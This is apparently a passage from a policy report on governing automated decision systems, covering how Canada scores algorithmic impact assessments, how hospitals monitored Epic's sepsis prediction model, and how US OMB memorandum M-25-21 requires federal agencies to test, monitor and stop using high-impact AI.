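Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, to find out which safeguards to plan for, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version on the government's open-data website. Afterwards they must review and update it on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The rule also applies to pilots that affect real people, so a Canadian department would have had to publish an assessment before running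 a trial like Amsterdam's.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department is doing to reduce the risk. In the risk questions, a department states whether the project needs new legal authority, whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain, and how badly the system could affect someone it wrongly includes or overlooks. The mitigation questions cover consultation, bias testing, record-keeping, appeals, monitoring and privacy.

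### From answers to an impact level

The answers add up to a maximum of 169 points for risk and 77 for mitigation. For example, a department might plan a system that recommends which disability claims to refuse.

| Risk area | Some of the department's answers | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The programme serves disadvantaged groups | 12 | 22 |
| System | An outside supplier developed it | 8 | 17 |
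| Algorithm | Its reasoning is hard to explain | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 6 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong refusal is hard to reverse | 32 | 52 |
| Data | It combines personal information from several sources | 28 | 55 |
| Total | | 95 | 169 |

The department's project scored 56% of the possible risk points, which puts it at Level III (high impact, 51% to 75%). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, and Level IV (very high) covers 76% and above.

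If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from its risk points. With 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the project's 95 risk points become 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to Level II. With 61, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. A department just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to find one more point, but going from 20 mitigation points to 40 doesn't change the score. A project that gets the deduction would need about 150 risk points before it is applied to reach Level IV.

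The official guide also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but on risk questions it gives departments a lower risk score for not knowing the answer. If 11 of the 95 points in the example came from questions the department could not answer, the score would be 84, which is Level II even without any deduction. Some questions have an "unsure" option, which reduces the problem, but many do not.

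### What each level requires

The table combines the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the latest amendments, with official guidance on peer review. The final wording may differ in places.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
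| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also directs people to an explanation | Notice that also directs people to an explanation |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal |
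| Monitoring | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Scheduled checks of outcomes |
| Contingency plans | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The monitoring requirements are the same at every impact level. The draft adds a duty to record complaints, unexpected effects and the occasions when staff override the system, and to use these records to correct problems. It does not set a number of complaints or overrides at which a department should stop using the system.

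In the example, one extra mitigation point would move the system from level III to level II. It could then refuse disability claims without a person making the final decision, and the department would no longer need a contingency plan.

### Planning to work without the system

Contingency planning is the part of the directive most relevant to switching off a harmful algorithm, because a department with a working fallback can decide to stop sooner. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires plans to recover a system that becomes unavailable and to continue the service in the meantime. The 2024 draft left this requirement out, but it appears to have been kept, since the Government of Canada's current *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* still lists contingency plans for levels III and IV among the documents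 a reviewer should receive.

In the earlier invented case, a rehearsed fallback that cut the time taken to decide from 50 weeks to 10 would have reduced the number of harmful decisions from 7,600 to 5,600, even if nobody had noticed the fault sooner.

Planning is also easiest before launch, while the staff who make the decisions by hand are still employed. The department can record how they make them and work out how many staff to keep.

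Some of the questions could reveal institutional dependence before it forms. Departments must state what would happen if they did not deploy the system, and one possible answer is that they could not deliver the service at all. They must also state whether the project will have major effects on staff numbers or roles, and whether they have a non-automated alternative for a long interruption. A department that plans to cut staff and has no alternative can see from its answers that it will struggle to switch the system off. But the question about an alternative belongs to the "system" area, which carries only a tenth of all risk points, so a department without an alternative can still be rated Level II, where it does not need a plan.

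Another weakness is that the requirement covers systems that become unavailable, as after a technical failure, rather than systems withdrawn deliberately. Quickly restoring the same model makes sense after a server failure, but not when the model was wrongly refusing benefits. A plan for deliberate withdrawal would also specify who may stop the system, which staff would take over and which cases could wait. The department would have to pay for those staff, as Shelby recommends. Even a good plan would have done little about Robodebt, because the promised savings were the obstacle to stopping it.

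### A published assessment for employment insurance

Canada's employment department has published a 20-page assessment of a machine-learning model for employment insurance, the benefit for people who lose their jobs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model identifies claims that would not change if recalculated, so officers can spend their time on others.

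The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model describes its purpose and how the department intends to control it. One well-chosen safeguard is that staff check a random sample of the claims for which the model predicts no change. If that prediction is wrong, the claimant may receive the wrong amount, and officers would otherwise have little reason to look at the file. The random checks let the department estimate how often these predictions are wrong.

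Another part of the answer is circular. When asked how it would keep the system to its intended purpose, the department first cited its compliance with the Treasury Board's rules, even though the assessment is supposed to help determine whether it complies.

The current questionnaire does not require a department to publish the numbers that would show whether such a safeguard works. It has no question about how many claims staff will check, how often the model is wrong or how many errors would lead the department to suspend it. It also does not require the error rate of the officers who previously did the work. A model that gets 1% of claims wrong and one that gets 20% wrong could therefore have nearly identical assessments. An assessment can show that a department has a monitoring process but may not show whether the process has found anything.

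### Few assessments and many systems

By spring 2024, five years after the directive took effect, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 that August. In November 2025 the government released its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions.

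Twenty-two assessments for 409 systems is about 5%, similar to the share of New York employers with a published audit and just as hard to interpret. The counts of assessments and systems are more than a year apart. Das and colleagues found that 44% of the registered systems were still in development and 39%, or about 160, were in use. Many of the systems transcribe meetings or search documents and make no decisions about people. About 88 use personal information, which is probably closer to the number that might need an assessment, though some of those are unfinished or exempt.

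Das and colleagues also classify 86% of the systems as internal. Some of these may still fall under the directive, because a tool that only officers use can influence what they decide about an applicant. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate until Canada marks which entries the directive covers. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, notes that only some of the required assessments are on the open-data website, and suggests that the register link to them. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promises a second version of the register by the end of 2026.

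Some important systems need no assessment at all. The Government of Canada lists several exclusions in its guide to the directive's scope:

- The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the law that created it. Its entry in the register describes a system that searches billions of records for fraudulent transactions.
- Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them. Routine retraining usually does not count.
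- National security systems are exempt, although the government encourages departments to comply where they can.
- Provincial governments and private companies are outside the directive, which covers about 97 federal institutions.

The exemption for older systems is especially unfortunate because departments have had the longest time to become dependent on them. The exclusion of simple calculations could also cause trouble. Robodebt's income averaging replaced the judgement of staff who used to check payroll records, so the rule should cover a similar Canadian system. But officials who regarded averaging as a simple calculation might decide that they did not need to assess it.

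It is harder to tell how many assessments were late. The Government of Canada's 2022 presentation *Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments* acknowledged that the directive did not specify when departments had to release assessments. The 2023 amendments required departments to release them before launching a system. The *Open Government Portal* gives release dates, such as December 2022 for the immigration department's assessment of tools that help process refugee sponsorship applications. A reader would also need the system's launch date to know whether an assessment came too late to influence it.

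The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identifies problems with contingency planning, peer review and the timing of release. The problems with peer review and release timing concern whether anyone outside a project can check it before launch.

### Departments that assess themselves

The main objection to this process is that the people who want to automate a decision also score the risk of doing so, and they rarely have a reason to give a score that counts against their own project. By the time they complete the final version of the assessment, they have already paid for the automated system. Their score also determines who must approve and review the project. Below Level IV, the department approves its own project, and at Level I no outside expert reviews it. A department that wrongly places a project at Level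 I therefore avoids the review most likely to find the mistake.

A Treasury Board official told Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, that assessments vary in quality and that agencies do not have to work with his team on them. The World Privacy Forum adds that misinterpreting a score is itself a risk. For example, a manager might take "moderate impact" to mean that the system is safe, when the label describes the stakes rather than the system's accuracy.

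Defenders of the directive can point to its requirement to publish assessments. If Australian officials had needed to publish a claim that Robodebt required no new legal authority, welfare lawyers could have challenged it before the first letters went out, without access to the software. Publication is less useful for claims about data quality or bias, which outsiders usually can't test. It also comes so close to launch that critics may have little time to respond.

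Peer review covers some of those technical claims. Reviewers first check the department's answers against its documents, and they should not continue until the department has resolved any discrepancy that affects the impact level. They may examine the model, its data and the results of bias tests. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. But it chooses the reviewers, much as New York employers choose their auditors, and may pay them. The official guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that departments must manage. Reviewers also cannot block a launch, because the assistant deputy minister can go ahead after considering their report and the department's response.

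Consultation brings in people with more reason to object. Departments must state whether they consulted the clients whom the system will affect most, but they may answer "no" and explain why. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67, or 87% of the total, and get its 15% deduction. Consultation also doesn't guarantee influence, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam found.

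Each of these replies would be stronger if someone outside the department could delay a launch. The Treasury Board can at Level IV, but few projects are likely to score that high. Its Secretariat oversees compliance at the other levels, though the directive is an internal government instruction, not an Act of Parliament. In *Directive*, a French-language legal paper that uses the Canadian directive as an example, Mabkhout argues that such directives guide officials but are not truly legally binding.

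### Evidence that an assessment changed a project

Canada's published assessments are a poor source of evidence on projects that an assessment stopped. Departments publish only the final version, shortly before launch, so a project they drop during design may leave no public record. Some departments may have abandoned bad ideas after completing the first questionnaire, but there appears to be no public count of such cases.

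The government could start by publishing the design-stage assessment beside the final one. If a department's risk points fell from 110 to 80, readers could see whether it had removed sensitive data, given staff the final decision or just given more favorable answers. A peer reviewer could confirm that the system itself had changed. An annual list of projects that departments assessed and then dropped would also help if it gave reasons, since many government software projects fail because of cost or delay.

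To show that assessments protect people, researchers would need to compare what happened to people under systems with and without them. The directive began to apply to new systems in April 2020, so researchers could compare how often appeals overturn decisions made with systems introduced just before and just after that date. The comparison would be rough, because newer systems may differ in other ways and people may not appeal. It would be more convincing if departments also published the complaints and overrides that the draft amendments would have them record.

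## Ongoing monitoring: sepsis prediction in hospitals

Canada's directive requires departments to check their systems' outcomes on a schedule, but it sets no threshold for switching a system off. Hospitals that use software to predict sepsis have had to set their own. In April 2020, less than four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts because nurses had complained that there were too many. Monitoring led the hospital to act on the excess alerts, but the same model had also been missing most sepsis cases, and researchers did not publish that finding until 2021.

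### Why hospitals adopted Epic's model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. Hospitals also have a reason to want help detecting it, since federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains.

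Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used at the time of that article. It released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was probably the easiest model to add for hospitals already using Epic's software. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Michigan set its threshold at 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

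### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model raised an alert for only 843 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 18% of all stays, including about 6,100 without sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

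Sensitivity depends on the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sepsis patients a model correctly flags against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

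Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way partly learns to recognise sepsis that a doctor has already recognised. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which researchers again found that the model looked accurate partly because it used information recorded after doctors suspected sepsis.

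The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not already received timely antibiotics, or about four a week. It could have helped them only if staff had acted on its alerts.

According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, Epic replied that the study produced many false positives because it set the alert threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would have missed even more cases and could not have changed the AUC. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and said they disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not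 rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's without testing the model on its own patients.

### A pause in the fourth week

US hospitals cancelled planned operations when COVID-19 reached them in early 2020, and their remaining patients were sicker on average. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted sepsis alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

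| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 case. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital's AI governing committee made the decision, and they blame dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers caused by the virus.

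Wong and his co-authors were more cautious. They did not measure accuracy, and they thought sicker patients could explain why a larger share had alerts. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct. The pause was still reasonable, because hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and staff already under great strain had to answer 43% more alerts.

An automatic check on the alert rate might have warned the hospital about a week sooner than the nurses did. It would have had to track the share of patients with an alert, because the total number of alerts barely changed for the first two weeks while the wards emptied. Still, detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it took less than four weeks in total, much less than in most cases outside finance.

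The nurses noticed the excess alerts because they had to answer them. A patient whom the model misses triggers no alert and looks like any other patient until a doctor finds the sepsis, which helps explain why the more serious fault lasted so much longer. Market-style monitoring, which issues warnings within seconds, can catch a surge in alerts but not a case that the software never flagged.

### Epic repaired the model

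Epic released a second version in November 2022, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can tune this version on its own past patients. Johnson and colleagues distinguish repairs like this one from abandoning an algorithm.

The repair worked fairly well. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But false alarms remained a burden. With each health system's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have had to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours.

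In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version of its sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Unlike an update to ChatGPT, Epic's new version helps patients only once their hospital adopts it. A developer that has replaced a weak model could set a date for withdrawing the old one.

Michigan had gone back to the original model. All four health systems used it for live alerts until they changed to the second version. Michigan made the change in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their criticism. The four systems could not run both versions silently for a fair comparison because they "were dependent on these models for clinical care" (Wong et al., 2026). This is a mild form of institutional dependence. Michigan had managed without the alerts in 2020, but by the time of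 the later study even a temporary break for research seemed impractical.

### Setting up a monitoring system

Monitoring should begin before staff see any alerts. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes "silent deployment", in which the model scores current patients but nobody acts on the scores. The hospital learns how accurate the model is on its own patients and how many alerts to expect, and can compare later results with these figures.

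It then has to track several things, because some faults show up within hours and others only after months. The measurements in the table follow the advice of Finlayson, Poursoltan and their colleagues, but the thresholds are invented.

| What the hospital tracks | What could go wrong | Earliest warning | Invented threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A software update changes how the records store a blood test | Hours | Twice as many missing values as usual |
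| Alert rate | The hospital starts to admit different patients | Days | Share of patients with an alert is 50% above normal for three days |
| Calibration | Scores become too high or too low | Weeks | Fewer than 5% or more than 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% develop sepsis |
| Outcomes by patient group | The model misses more cases in one group | Months | Sensitivity for any group falls 10 percentage points |

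Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, about ten of them should develop it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts twice the actual risk for every patient.

The first two measurements are fast because they don't depend on anyone's diagnosis, but they can't show whether the alerts are right. They also miss the silent degradation that Shelby describes. Staff reports can catch some of these problems. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to have an easy way to report alerts that conflict with their own judgement, and to hear back about what happened to the report.

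A monitoring threshold protects patients only if someone is required to act when the model crosses it. At Michigan, the governing committee could act. A hospital could also let a senior doctor on duty pause the alerts until the committee meets, since a fault may appear between meetings. The committee could then address the problem without switching the model off, by raising the alert threshold, limiting the model to certain wards or having it retrained.

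During a pause, staff go back to examining patients themselves, perhaps with the simple rules based on temperature, pulse and similar signs that hospitals used before. The model can keep calculating scores in the background, as Epic's first version did at the four health systems after the second version replaced it. This lets the hospital see when the scores return to normal before it turns the alerts back on.

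### When a useful alert looks like a mistake

Outcomes are harder to measure than they appear in the table, because alerts are meant to change them. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Another 20 cases occur among the 900 unflagged patients. Staff act on the alerts, and early treatment prevents 30 of the 50 cases.

| Invented case | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients early |
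|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 50 | 20 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Alerts that look correct | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity in the records | 71% | 50% |
| Total sepsis cases | 70 | 40 |

The model gives the same scores in both columns. In the second, the hospital records 30 correct alerts as false alarms because the patients never became ill. Sensitivity appears to fall by 21 points, well past the invented threshold of ten, so a committee following the rule would pause a model that was preventing 30 cases per 1,000 patients. If the committee instead retrained the model on these records, the new version might score patients like those 30 as low risk.

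Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model's alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%. However, the share of unflagged patients who remain well stays reliable as long as the model affects treatment only through its alerts. In the example, it is 880 out of 900 in both columns.

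Sepsis alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Researchers often identify sepsis partly from a doctor's orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If a doctor orders both because of an alert, a patient who has no infection may be recorded as a sepsis case that the model predicted. Researchers checked for this problem in the 2026 validation and found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived. This is reassuring but doesn't rule the problem out.

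*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that steady accuracy may sometimes hide harm. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will die whatever doctors do, they may withhold a treatment that would have worked. The patient then dies, and the prediction counts as correct. A hospital therefore can't judge whether a model is harmful just from whether its accuracy falls.

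### Correcting for treatment, and the cost

The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and see how many develop sepsis. In the example, the hospital would need to withhold about 96 alerts to estimate the share of alerts that are correct to within ten percentage points. If it withheld one alert in ten, it would need 9,600 patients to reach that number, and about 29 of the patients whose alerts were withheld would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. Ansari and his co-authors consider this ethically troubling once alerts are part of normal care. The experiment is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help, so a hospital should ideally run it when it first introduces the model.

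Another method is to examine only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since an alert did not change their outcomes. These patients differ from the rest because doctors are more likely to treat those with high scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the method can still work if either doctors decide whom to treat using only information the hospital also records and adjusts for, or any bias in their choices stays constant over time.

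Feng's team, which included staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), added up small departures from the expected results until the total crossed a limit, so that even a gradual decline would eventually set off an alarm. They tried this on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, and the alarm went off during the pandemic. The alarm comes later when doctors trust a model, because they treat nearly everyone it flags and few untreated high-risk patients are left to study. The delay would be longest where a faulty model has the most influence.

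Hospitals could also track deaths or other outcomes for all patients, which is simple and withholds nothing from any of them. But deaths may fall because the season has changed or doctors have a better drug, and they may stay level because staff ignore an accurate model.

Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that estimates how much sepsis the additional treatment prevented, then uses that estimate to calculate how well the model would have performed without the treatment. In their simulations, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. The correction depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can prove that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. It also assumes one prediction per patient or stay, so it does not yet suit a model like Epic's, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

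None of these methods is good enough to use alone. A hospital might do best to combine the fast measurements, which treatment distorts less, with an occasional expert review of patients' notes. The review should include some patients who had no alert, because the missed cases are among them.

### Small groups take longer

A hospital that checks each group of patients separately has fewer cases for each check. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months of the 2026 validation, but only 32 were in Asian patients. If the model normally catches 60% of cases, the hospital needs about 190 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about 47 cases to notice a fall to 40% with the same chance and risk.

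| Patients at Michigan | Sepsis cases in four months | Time to notice a fall to 50% | Time to notice a fall to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,078 | 3 weeks | 5 days |
| Black | 137 | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Hispanic | 45 | 17 months | 4 months |
| Asian | 32 | 2 years | 6 months |

The same fault could therefore last more than 30 times as long for Asian patients as for white patients before the hospital had enough evidence to act. These times are slightly too short, because a hospital that checks every week needs more cases to avoid false alarms, and smaller hospitals would take even longer.

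Pooling records from many hospitals would shorten the wait, but it could hide a fault at one of them. The same model can behave very differently from place to place: the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The researchers also checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the groups' underlying rates of sepsis seemed to explain any they found. But the check could easily have missed a moderate difference in the smallest groups.

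### How many hospitals check their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models report checking them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey carried out in 2024. Among hospitals that used such models, these shares said they had made each kind of check:

| Check | Any models | All or most models | Did not know |
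|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

An earlier University of Minnesota study of the 2023 survey reported lower figures, with 61% of hospitals having evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to MedTech Dive, these evaluations used local data. The figures are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang's team found for all or most models in the same year, so the earlier study's figures were probably lower because it counted different survey answers.

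Even the lower figures may be too high. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, though the researchers weighted the results to allow for this. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital, but IT staff were the group least often responsible for evaluating models. A hospital could also report that it monitors its models whether it checks alert counts once a year or reviews missed cases every month. According to the Minnesota researchers, hospitals with less money or expertise were less likely to check their models, as were those that relied on outside developers.

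### The FDA's part

US regulators have not settled how much monitoring to require. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued in January 2026, explains which software the agency treats as a medical device. Software that supports a critical, time-sensitive decision remains a device, because doctors are unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for its advice. CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists sepsis alerts among the examples of such software. The guidance isn't binding, and it does not cover how hospitals or developers should monitor the software after launch.

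In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked which measurements people used in real hospitals, what result should trigger a closer look and how they responded when a model got worse. It said the questions did not represent a new policy. The need for better monitoring is clear, since *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

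*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider making vendors responsible for monitoring. A vendor such as Epic could combine results from hundreds of hospitals, find faults in small patient groups sooner and warn every customer at once. But it would also be judging its own product, and Epic's first figures for its sepsis model were far better than what Michigan found. Hospitals would still need to check the vendor's results on their own patients and keep the power to pause the alerts.

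## Rules that combine the safeguards: US federal agencies and the EU AI Act

Most US hospitals can decide how to monitor a sepsis model and when to pause it. Since 3 April 2026, however, federal agencies, including the one that runs hospitals for military veterans, have had to test, assess and monitor their most consequential AI systems or stop using them. The EU's AI Act combines similar safeguards and also covers private companies, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main requirements until at least December 2027.

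### What federal agencies must do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set out the US rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, health, job or access to government services.

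OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when an agency relies on it for certain purposes, such as diagnosing patients, screening job applicants, deciding who gets a benefit or detecting fraud. An official can reject the presumption in writing. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. However, OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt's income averaging would therefore be exempt, even if it did serious harm.

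Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the agency can give the system test cases and examine its answers. The agency also writes an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights, and compares its expected benefit with the existing process. This comparison is an improvement on Canada's questionnaire, which does not require the error rate of the officers a system replaces, although a US agency may describe the benefit in words instead of numbers.

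An employee of the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the remaining risk. The reviewer can record objections, but M-25-21 gives them no power to block the launch.

Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects, train the staff who operate it and, where practicable, add a fail-safe that limits serious harm. It must also, "when appropriate", give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

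### A duty to stop without proof of harm

An agency that does not meet these requirements must "safely discontinue" its use of the system, so OMB uses disabling to enforce the other safeguards. In most of the earlier cases, someone had to discover the harm before anyone considered stopping. Under M-25-21, a missing test or assessment is reason enough to stop, and the agency can find such a gap in its own files. In principle, this removes the detection delay for a system that lacks the required checks, but not for one that passes a poor check.

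Agencies must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level. OMB leaves them to decide what that level is.

But an AI tool can lack a required safeguard without causing harm. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help doctors review colonoscopy results. If such a tool finds cancers that doctors would have missed, switching it off because its paperwork is incomplete could hurt patients. OMB therefore lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights.

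The chief AI officer can also grant a waiver if meeting a requirement would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This second ground is much harder to defend, because it lets an agency's dependence on an algorithm override its duty to stop using it. An agency that has let its caseworkers go can more easily show that it needs its algorithm than one that kept enough of them to take over. M-25-21 does not require an agency with a waiver to become less dependent, and the agency can renew the waiver every year without limit. The algorithm in the earlier invented example, which made 50 harmful decisions a week, would make another 2,600 if a waiver kept it running until the first annual renewal.

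The chief AI officer cannot delegate waiver decisions, must report them to OMB within 30 days and must normally publish a summary. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and an official with no stake in the system might be stricter.

Pilots are exempt from the requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people should be able to opt out. Agencies need some exemption so they can run trials to collect evidence, but OMB doesn't limit how many people a pilot can include or how many months it can last. The UK tax authority's child benefit pilot lasted less than a year, but the authority still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants.

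### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies had a year to comply, and many of the requirements resembled ones the Biden administration had introduced in March 2024. Even so, MeriTalk reported before the deadline that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

FedScoop reporters contacted 28 federal agencies and examined their public inventories of how they use AI, with widely varying results (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

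| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though the inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished |
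| State | Retired one high-impact use and listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

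The threat of having to stop probably encouraged some agencies to finish their work. Veterans Affairs completed nine entries for each of 90 uses, and it would have had less reason to do that much paperwork if nothing depended on it. But a completed entry shows only that somebody wrote an answer. The department withdrew four uses, about 4% of its total, and may have done so for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as cost.

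The two uses that the Energy Department reclassified were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at a national laboratory. The reclassification may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. It also meant the department no longer had to apply the safeguards to those uses.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop described only one active waiver, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

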